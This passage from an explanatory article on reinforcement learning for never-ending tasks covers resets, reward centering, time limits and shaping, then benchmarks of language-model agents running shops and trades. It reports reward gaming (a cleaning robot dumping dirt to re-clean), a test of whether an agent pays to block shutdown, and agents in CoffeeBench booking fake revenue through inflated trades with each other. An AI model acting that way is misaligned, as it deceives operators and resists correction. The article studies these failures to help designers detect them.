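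- In five tasks, there are no resets.
- In five, the environment resets when the body falls or flips over, with a penalty of 10.
- In five, the agent chooses at every step how likely a reset should be.

Without resets, none of the four algorithms tested on the simulated bodies learned to swim, to stand up from lying down or to walk on an ant-like body reasonably well in most runs. The team then added random resets with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much the best of these three rates increased each algorithm's advantage over a policy that acts at random:

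| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Walking (ant) | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |

Not every difference in the experiment was statistically significant, and resets made little difference in two easier tasks, reaching and pushing.

The recordings suggest two explanations. In the standing task, DDPG stayed in one low posture for long periods, although it could have got out of it, and a reset moved it elsewhere. In the swimming task, TD3 instead let the angle of the swimmer's front tip drift to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, within a million steps. The swimmer's posture was familiar, but the network kept receiving angle values unlike any it had learned from. Converting all angles to a single turn improved DDPG, TD3 and SAC by between 347% and 1,608% without resets. A designer can apply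 the same fix to any input that grows without limit, such as the total distance a cleaning robot has driven.

Resets aren't always useful. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) trained an agent to drive a car out of a valley. Random resets sped up learning when the valley was deep and the only reward was at the goal. They gave no benefit in a shallower valley, where the agent reliably found the goal without them.

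Another option is to make the agent explore more when it stops improving. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, studied a simulated robot arm that often stayed still or pressed against its joint limit when nothing returned it to its starting position. Their method makes the arm's actions more random whenever its average reward over 100 steps is no higher than over the previous 100. In simulation, this recovered the performance lost without resets. It also worked on a real robot arm whose maintenance task was to keep a falling ball above a line on a screen, but they ran each method only once. An agent that maintains its condition well has a flat average reward, so this rule would keep adding randomness about half the time. The designer may want to turn it off after training.

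### What a reset should cost

If resets continue in operation, the penalty for each one affects what the agent learns. Farrahi and Mahmood give the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays up, plus its forward speed. In the episodic version, a fall forfeits all later rewards. In the continuing version, the robot was returned to its feet after a fall, and it learned to dive forward over and over because diving is faster than hopping. When Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward of 1 and added a penalty of 500 per fall, the robot learned to hop as well in the continuing version as in the episodic one.

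Wan and colleagues compared reset costs of 1 and 100. The results below are for 10,000 steps with the trained policy, and the reward per step excludes the reset cost:

| Algorithm and task | Resets at cost 1 | Resets at cost 100 | Reward at cost 1 | Reward at cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, Humanoid | 274.6 | 5.5 | 6.21 | 7.78 |
| SAC, Humanoid | 215.3 | 2.2 | 7.64 | 7.61 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 201.7 | 111.8 | 7.66 | 6.28 |
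| PPO, Ant | 204.9 | 5.5 | 2.34 | 4.08 |
| TD3, Ant | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.88 | 4.33 |

A perfect learner could not have produced the first row. A policy that earns more and resets less is better at either cost, so TD3 should have found it at a cost of 1 too. The higher cost evidently helped the algorithm learn, although it hurt learning in other cases, such as TD3 on Ant. A designer who has calculated the break-even cost of replacing a robot may therefore get a better policy by training with a different cost, as long as the final comparison uses the real one.

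When agents chose their own resets instead of using predefined ones, PPO did better on two tasks, but all four algorithms did considerably worse on Humanoid. There, DDPG reset about 3,100 times in 10,000 steps and earned a reward of 4.1 per step, less than the 4.6 that a random policy earns with predefined resets.

### Why a constant in the reward hurts

Adding the same number to every reward cannot change the best policy in an endless run. But when Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward, performance fell sharply for almost every combination of algorithm and task. On HalfCheetah, a running task with predefined resets, the algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over a random policy. On Humanoid, DDPG, TD3 and SAC ended up worse than random.

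The cause is the large term r̄/(1 − γ) that every discounted value contains. To derive it, write each reward as the average r̄ plus its difference from the average. The value of a state s is then

v_γ(s) = r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) + E[(r₀ − r̄) + γ(r₁ − r̄) + γ²(r₂ − r̄) + …]

The first sum is the large term. The second is the centered value, which contains all the differences between states. For the honest cleaning robot with γ at 0.99, the values are:

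| Floor | 1 per clean step | The same, plus 100 on every step | Centered value, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.99 | 10,090.99 | 0.08 |
| Dirty | 90.08 | 10,090.08 | −0.83 |

With the extra 100, an error of just 0.1% in one value is about 10, eleven times the difference between clean and dirty.

The constant also distorts the robot's preferences early in training. Suppose all Q-values start at 0, each update moves one Q-value a tenth of the way to its target, and the robot happens to dump dirt on a clean floor first. It receives 101, so the Q-value of dumping rises to about 10 while the others stay at 0. The robot now prefers dumping, and only random exploration can raise the Q-values of the other actions. If the Q-values were stored in a table, training would eventually correct this. In a neural network, a change to one estimate also changes others, so the errors can last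 much longer.

A higher discount factor has a similar effect because it increases 1/(1 − γ). When Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, the algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage on Humanoid with predefined resets. A few combinations of algorithm and task improved, including TD3 on the swimming task.

In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that after 80,000 steps in the ten-server queue, Q-learning had learned values of about 268 with γ = 0.99 and 1,434 with γ = 0.999. A good policy earns about 2.6 per step, so the correct values for γ = 0.999 are near 2,600, far above the learned ones.

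### Reward centering

Reward centering removes most of the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from every reward during learning. For Q-learning, the error after each step is the same as in differential Q-learning, except for the γ:

δ = reward − R̄ + γ × (highest Q in the new state) − (Q of the action just taken)

As before, the agent then adds αδ to the Q-value of the action and ηαδ to R̄.

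Suppose R̄ is 0.5, the Q-value of cleaning a dirty floor is −0.4, and the highest Q-value on a clean floor is 0.3. The robot cleans a dirty floor, earns 0 for that step, and finds the floor clean on the next. With γ = 0.99,

δ = 0 − 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.197

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the Q-value of cleaning rises from −0.4 to about −0.38, and R̄ rises from 0.5 to about 0.51. If every reward were 100 higher and R̄ had already adjusted to 100.5, the error would still be 0.197, so the constant would not affect the update.

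R̄ doesn't have to be exact. If it is off by k, every value is off by k/(1 − γ), but the differences between values stay the same. For the cleaning robot with these settings, Naik and colleagues' convergence formula gives a final R̄ of 0.898 instead of 0.909. This error adds about 1.1 to every value, compared with 91 without centering.

A running average of the rewards is simpler, but exploration lowers it. For a robot that acts at random on 10% of steps, it would leave an offset of about 3 in every value. Wan and colleagues found that the running average still worked surprisingly well, but updating R̄ with the error δ worked better overall. The table shows how much that method increased each algorithm's advantage over a random policy, averaged over the 15 simulated-body tasks. The last column leaves out the swimming task because of its large effect on the averages.

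| Algorithm | Average gain, all 15 tasks | Average gain without swimming |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

SAC's average gain comes almost entirely from a 2,273% gain in the swimming task, so 7% is a better guide to what a designer can expect. DQN gained 11% on average across the Atari games.

Centering makes a high discount factor much safer when there are resets. On Humanoid with predefined resets, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced DDPG's advantage by 75% without centering and by 3% with it. Without resets, centering often didn't help. On the ant-like body, the same change reduced TD3's advantage by 60% without centering and by 66% with it. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because none of the algorithms could solve such tasks even at γ = 0.99, and a longer horizon makes them even harder. Centering corrects the scale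 of the values but doesn't give the agent the experience it lacks, so a designer should still try several discount factors.

The method can also become unstable in deeper networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) traces this to how algorithms compute δ when averaging it over a batch of steps, and proposes a different calculation that reduces the instability.

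Centering is unsuitable for tasks that end. If an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal, its average reward is −1, and subtracting that average turns every reward into 0. The agent then has no reason to reach the goal.

### Time limits that exist only in training

Engineers often train an agent for an endless task in short runs, because restarting from different states gives it more varied experience. The time limit is then part of the training procedure, not the task. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real end, it counts all the rewards that would have followed as zero.

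Suppose the cleaning robot trains in runs of 20 steps and cannot tell how much time is left. The cut-offs then look like a 1-in-20 chance that the task ends after any step, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The service lowers reward by 3 once and raises it by 0.1 on each later step. Those later gains are now worth about 1.6 instead of 9.9, so the robot learns to refuse the service. A robot that can see the clock has no reason to clean on the last step, because the benefit would come after the run.

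*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of behaviour in Hopper. An agent that knew the remaining time in a 300-step run learned to leap forward just before the end. Leaping is right if the task really lasts 300 steps, but in an endless task the robot would fall.

Their solution for endless tasks is to include the value of the state at the cut-off in the learning target, which is the number towards which the algorithm adjusts its estimate. Resets that also happen in operation need a different target, as Farrahi and Mahmood describe:

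| Event | Learning target |
|---|---|
| The task really ends | Reward |
| A training time limit stops the run | Reward + γ × value of the state at the cut-off |
| A reset that also happens in operation | Reward, including the reset cost, + γ × value of the state after the reset |

Suppose the robot waits on a clean floor, earns a reward of 1, and the time limit then stops the run with the floor still clean. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 90.99, or about 91. Treating the cut-off as a terminal state gives a target of 1.

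With the correct target, Hopper learned from runs of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Pardo and colleagues also trained an agent in 50-step runs to push a cube to one goal after another. Over 1,000 steps, it reached far more goals than an agent that treated the cut-offs as ends. In a small grid world, the correction also sped up learning and almost eliminated the harm from keeping a large store of past experience.

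*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments that reports real ends and cut-offs as separate signals. Mistakes are still possible when a program stores several runs one after another. *rl-triton* (2026) points out that the next stored value after a cut-off belongs to the following run, so the program has to supply the value of the cut-off state separately. If the robot's run stops on a dirty floor and the next starts on a clean one, using the next run's value would teach the robot that dirt can disappear by itself.

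### Shaping rewards in an endless run

Potential-based shaping can also help when rewards are rare. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) tested the average-reward version on a simulated robot that sweeps a building. The advice given to the robot was to stay in the kitchen, which needed the most cleaning. The potential was 1 for actions that kept the robot in the kitchen and fell with distance outside it, so the robot gained reward by approaching the kitchen and lost reward by leaving.

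The team compared shaping with shielding, which blocks any action that violates the advice. When only the kitchen got dirty, both methods learned much faster than an agent without advice, and shielding had the better start. When parts of the corridor also got dirty, the shielded robot never discovered them. The shaped robot still started faster than the one without advice and also learned to sweep the corridor. Shielding is therefore better for a rule the robot must never break, while shaping suits advice that may be wrong.

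They also turned pole balancing into a continuing task. The agent earned a reward of 1 on each step that the pole was nearly upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and it had to swing the pole back up after a fall. Without advice, it failed to keep the cart in range in most trials. Advice about the range greatly improved learning with both shaping and shielding. When the advice wrongly gave the limit as 2 units, the agent earned more with shaping than with shielding.

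Even with shaping, exploration reduced the average reward. In another sweeping task, all the dirt came from a person walking around, and the advice used for shaping was to keep the person in sight. The shaped robot never reached the best average reward because it kept taking random actions throughout learning and sometimes lost sight of the person.

### Learning from one unbroken run

Learning without resets seems likely to need more data, because the agent has to travel to every state it wants to learn about. Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, proved that this isn't always so. The comparison is with a learner that can test any action in any state at will. For a broad class of environments, and if the required accuracy is high enough, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows in the same way for both learners:

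S × A × D/ε²

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and ε is how far the learned policy's average reward may fall below the best. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to travel between. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Earlier guarantees for a single run had D² in place of D, so for a diameter of 100 the new bound is lower by a factor of 100.

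The algorithm saves steps by collecting data in proportions the environment can easily supply. Under the honest policy, the cleaning robot's floor is dirty on one step in eleven. Taking half the samples from dirty floors would require 5.5 steps per sample, while taking one in eleven from dirty floors requires one. The algorithm first explores, favouring the actions it has tried least, and records how often it visits each state and action. It then collects new data in roughly those proportions and calculates a lower bound on its policy's average reward and an upper bound on the best possible average. It stops when the two bounds are within ε of each other, and otherwise tries again with more data. An operator therefore knows when training is complete, whereas many guarantees hold only in the limit and give no stopping point.

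This result suggests that learning in one run need not cause the failures that Wan and colleagues found without resets. But it doesn't show how to fix them, because Wang's algorithm requires a finite number of states and has not been tested with neural networks. The algorithm also assumes that the learner knows the reward for every state and action and can get from any state to any other. A robot that might fall down the stairs during training doesn't meet the last condition.

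## Checking the reward in agents that stay on

Training can fail even when the reward is sound, and a robot trained on a flawed reward may look excellent throughout. The designer therefore has to test the trained agent as well as the reward formula, and judge the agent by a score other than the reward.

### A separate score

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each cleaning and, halfway through training, learns to dump dirt so that it can clean it up again. Its reward rises from 0.09 to 0.50 per step, which looks like a sudden improvement on the training curve. But the share of clean steps, measured by a camera the robot cannot reach, falls from 91% to 50%.

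In DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds from 2017, the agent receives a reward, but the researchers judge the agent by a separate performance score that it never observes.

Comparing the agent's reward and score with those of the honest policy also helps locate a fault. If the agent earns more reward than the honest policy but gets a lower score, the reward is wrong. If both are lower, the reward does not favour the agent's behaviour, and the more likely cause is poor learning, memory or planning.

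The score becomes less reliable if the designer also uses it to choose between robots. A designer who trains 100 robots and keeps the one with the best score will favour any robot that happens to fool the camera. The final check needs a measurement that wasn't used in the selection, such as a person inspecting the floor on random days.

### Six tests for the robot

The designer should switch learning off during these tests and run them in a simulator first.

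1. Search for loops that pay. Take each part of the reward that pays for an event, and add it up over every loop. In a large world, train a second agent on that part alone and watch what it does. A bad result is a positive total that the agent can collect repeatedly by its own actions. With 1 per cleaning, the second agent will alternate between dumping and cleaning. The designer then checks whether the full reward makes this worthwhile, which it doesn't if the robot also earns 1 per clean step and the cleaning bonus is below 1.

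2. Run far beyond the training length. Let the agent work without resets for hundreds of times as long as a training run, and plot the score over time. A bad result is a score that declines or suddenly drops to zero. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of jamming under the sofa for good. In 20-step runs, 99% of runs show no fault, but over 10,000 steps the robot jams with a probability of more than 99%. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 2,000, the designer needs about 6,000 steps without a jam.

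3. Disturb the condition and time the recovery. Put dirt on the floor and count the steps until it is clean again. The honest robot needs one. A bad result is a slow recovery or none, which an average can hide when disturbances are rare. If dirt arrived only once in 1,000 clean steps, a robot that took 20 steps to remove it would still keep the floor clean 98% of the time.

4. Leave the agent with nothing to do. Stop all dirt from arriving and record the robot's actions for 1,000 steps. It should wait. If it dumps dirt, the reward or the training is at fault. If it keeps scrubbing a clean floor, the designer has probably left out a cost, because with 1 per clean step and free cleaning, scrubbing earns as much as waiting. A charge of 0.01 per cleaning breaks the tie.

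5. Check whether the agent creates the problems it is paid to fix. Count how often a clean floor gets dirty while the robot works, and compare this with a period when a person does the cleaning. Without the robot, 1,000 clean steps should produce about 100 new messes, and usually between 81 and 119. A robot that dumps dirt on one clean step in twenty would produce about 145. Its score would be 87% instead of 91%, which the designer might have put down to a dirty month. The count has to be per clean step, because a floor that is already dirty cannot get dirty again.

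6. Offer the agent a stop. Announce a shutdown and let the robot prevent it by giving up some reward, starting with 0.01 and then trying 1, 10 and 100. A bad result is that it pays. With shutdown valued at zero and γ at 0.99, the robot would pay the first three prices. Then put the switch within its reach. If it presses the switch while the owner still wants the floor cleaned, the reward for stopping is too high. The test should cover both clean and dirty floors, since the value of continuing differs between them.

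### Trained to finish, deployed to maintain

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands or placing orders. Reinforcement learning has improved such models most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

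It takes time to confirm that maintenance has worked. Suppose a server runs out of memory and an agent restarts it. The server is running when checked one minute later, so the agent passes. But if the program still leaks memory, the server will fail again tomorrow, after the task has ended. An agent trained on many such tasks has had little reason to look for the leak.

Models can finish longer and longer tasks. The evaluator METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that models are rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research and development (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

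A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep something in good order. If upkeep consisted of ten tasks in a row, each as long as the time horizon and with an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. In real upkeep, an agent would do better than this if it noticed and repaired its mistakes, and worse if each mistake made the next task harder.

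### Code that inherits its own mistakes

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 100 sequences of three real changes, which they built from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code they had produced themselves. Five coding systems, each with two models, gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Hidden tests determined whether each change worked.

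The new change worked 5.6 percentage points less often when agents built on their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. It was 14.0 points when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass:

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
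| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agents' earlier code worked, it was as good a starting point as the developers'. The losses came from faults the agents had left in their code and almost never repaired. In one project, an agent's first change failed because of how the code split its input into lines. The agent reused that logic in the next task and failed again, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

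The instructions explain part of the gap, because they covered only the new change and not repairs to old ones, and the agents could not see the hidden tests. The rest comes from ordinary errors in earlier changes, which had never worked. Forgetting does not explain the gap, because the agent began each task in a fresh session in both versions. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents check that all earlier tests still pass before they finish. A designer can encourage this by basing the reward after every change on the whole test suite, instead of only on the tests for the new change.

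Three changes may be too few for badly organised code to do harm. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found that building on agent code more often lowered later success, across four benchmarks and four models, but its chains had only two steps. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites a study in which agents built on their own code through 98 milestones and the pass rate fell from 80% to 38%. The pass rate alone doesn't show how much of that fall came from poor structure, inherited failures or harder tasks late in the sequence. The question matters in practice because maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of the lifetime cost of software, according to *SWE-CI* (2026), which also found that leading models struggle to sustain code quality as a project evolves.

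### Running a business for months

Business simulations test upkeep over a longer period. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), this line of work started in 2025 with Vending-Bench, in which a model ran one vending machine over roughly two thousand messages. Models lost track of what they were doing and seldom recovered.

A much larger version is now available. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, put one agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. It started with 40,000 yuan and chose from 1,372 products. Orders took three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The score was cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost, so the agent gained nothing by selling off its stock before the last day. These are the averages over three runs per model:

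| Controller | Final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Simple restocking rules | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

All 15 runs by language models made money, but only the three by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, partly because it kept so little on the shelves. On average, each of its machines was empty on a quarter of days, sometimes while suitable products sat in the warehouse.

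Shi and colleagues also compared days 16 to 45 with days 136 to 165. Assets grew more slowly in the later period in 13 of the 15 runs. This gives little sign that the agents learned from experience, but it doesn't prove that their decisions got worse, because weather, holidays and stock levels differed between the periods.

Individual mistakes are easier to interpret. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, with 2,158 units already in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to revisit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before, and added four items. GLM-5.3-Flash tried four impossible restocking orders on day 163, corrected them, and tried the same four on day 168. Each of these mistakes lowered the quantity the agent was told to maximise, so the stated objective did not reward them. The agents could look up their stock at any time,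 but the logs do not show whether they forgot to look or misjudged what they found.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tests memory. Twelve models each completed three one-year runs of a simulated start-up, beginning each run with $200,000. The conversation kept only the last 20 turns, so anything older survived only if the agent had written it in a notepad. About a third of the clients were dishonest, and their jobs grew to at least three times the stated size once accepted.

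Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently grew their capital, and each ended with over $1 million on average. Two more models made a profit on average, and the other seven lost money. He et al. found that notepad use was the best predictor of success. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run, and all 12 jobs it accepted from dishonest clients failed.

But good notes weren't enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more notes per turn than GLM-5 but finished with $103,000 to GLM-5's $1.21 million. In one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking deadlines and a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four jobs on the next turn without inspecting them, even though the rule was still in its context. A longer history did not reliably help either. Three of the four models tested did better with 30 turns than with 20, but all four got worse once the history passed a certain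 length.

The prompt may have caused some of these failures. It told agents to have active tasks at all times and to run several at once when possible, although it also warned that this slows each task down. Sonnet 4.6 ran about seven tasks at once. He et al. count this as poor planning, but an agent that followed the advice too literally would do the same.

### A target that pays for a loop

Real trials are rarer. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model ran a small shop, but we cannot tell from a single shop how the same model would have behaved under a different target. The paper tests the effect of targets in a simulated coffee trade, where language models run two farms, two roasting firms and two retailers. When told to maximise net income over 90 days, no evaluated agent traded with its rival roaster.

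The team then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days. It told them they would be replaced if they missed the target and that profit was irrelevant to their evaluation. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold each other 30 kg of coffee at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run the price was $1,000 per kilogram, so each booked $30,000 of revenue and ended up with as much coffee as before. This is a rewarded loop like dumping and cleaning, but it takes two agents, so a search that considers one agent at a time would miss it.

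Changing the target to net income did not remove the loop. Under the simplest accounting rules, a firm could sell a kilogram of cheap beans for $12,000 and buy another kilogram at the same price, booking the sale as profit and recording the purchase as a $12,000 asset. One firm turned away real customers because roasting for them would have used up its expensive kilogram.

Sugiura and colleagues then had the environment revalue all stock at market prices on the last day, ignoring trades between firms that had also traded in the opposite direction. The number of runs with inflated two-way trades, out of three, was:

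| Model running the rival firm | Revenue target | Net income, no revaluation | Net income, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two GPT-6 Astra agents also adapted to the revaluation. Before the end, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule allowed. They could exploit even a careful ledger because they knew how the environment would calculate the figure.

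The target was at fault in these failures, because the agents met it by remembering the rules and planning ahead. Better memory would not have helped, and a weaker planner might not have found the scheme. But the target was only part of the cause, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to trade at inflated prices under the same pressure. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either prohibiting fraud or warning of an audit, also stopped these trades.

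### Sharing a stock that regrows

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models in a simulation called GovSim. In one task, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch as much as they choose, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the stock returns to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, it collapses for good. Two equivalent tasks involve grazing and pollution. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. When a greedy newcomer joined after three months, a form of disturbance test, that fell to 5 of 15, though with so few runs the difference could be chance.

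Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing task with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed. They also ran two variants. One added a hint that stated how much the group could take without reducing next month's stock. The other had the agents remove rubbish from a shared house, with the same underlying arithmetic. The table shows how many months the agents lasted on average:

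| Model | Fishing | Fishing with the hint | Removing rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |

The GPT-4o mini agents emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each, instead of a possible 120 each over the year. Piatti and colleagues attribute such failures to poor foresight. The hint supports this explanation because it does part of the calculation for the model, and so does the rubbish version, because it changes only the description and not the incentives. But an agent that expects the others to empty the lake gains little by holding back, so distrust could also lead the agents to empty it in the first month.

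Some newer models still do poorly on a variant of GovSim. In one set of runs in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 10.8 rounds on average and Qwen 3.5 Flash only 2.8. Before blaming an agent for a collapse, the designer should calculate whether any policy could have prevented it, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) does for a shared energy supply. The same calculation for the robot's floor shows that no policy could keep it clean 95% of the time.

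In all these simulations, the models were given their objective in a prompt after being trained on other rewards, which makes the causes of their errors harder to separate. An agent that orders stock it doesn't need may have planned badly, or it may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, such as always taking some action. Either cause could also explain the runaway additions in BioBlue. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on different rewards and running them all in the same simulated shop.

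### What an agent carries forward

Over months of work, an agent accumulates notes, permissions, unfinished orders and habits, all of which affect what it does next. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey this accumulated state in 435 works. They recommend checking six properties of every stored item. Suppose the cleaning robot has a note not to clean the study:

| Property | What the designer needs to know | The robot's note |
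|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits the item to influence an action | The owner gave the order |
| Scope | Where, when and for whom it applies | The study, until Friday |
| Mutability | Whether someone can change it, and whether it expires | The owner can withdraw it |
| Provenance | Where it came from and when | The owner, on Monday morning |
| Recoverability | Whether the agent can undo what followed from it | The robot can list the cleanings it skipped |
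| Actionability | Whether it is evidence, a preference or a rule | A rule |

If a robot is told to avoid the study temporarily but shortens its notes to save space and keeps only "avoid the study", the room may stay dirty for years. The cause will be the missing details in its notes, not the reward or the learning algorithm.

Ding and colleagues also list five conditions that should hold as records change. A record should not gain authority or a wider scope when the agent copies or summarises it. Deleting a record should remove what the agent derived from it. Each record should keep its source attached, and the operator should be able to trace an action back to the records behind it to reverse the effects. They found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. They call rollback, the ability to return to an earlier state, the rarest capability.

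Some actions have effects outside the agent's memory. Deleting a mistaken sales forecast does not cancel the order for 80 units that an agent placed because of it. The operator needs a log that connects the order to the forecast, so that someone can cancel the order or return the goods.

An agent that passes the six tests with an empty memory may fail them after a year of storing notes, so the designer should repeat the tests on a copy of the agent with its accumulated memory. If the copy fails but the same policy passes with its memory cleared, the problem is in the records or in how the agent uses them, and changing the reward is unlikely to fix it.
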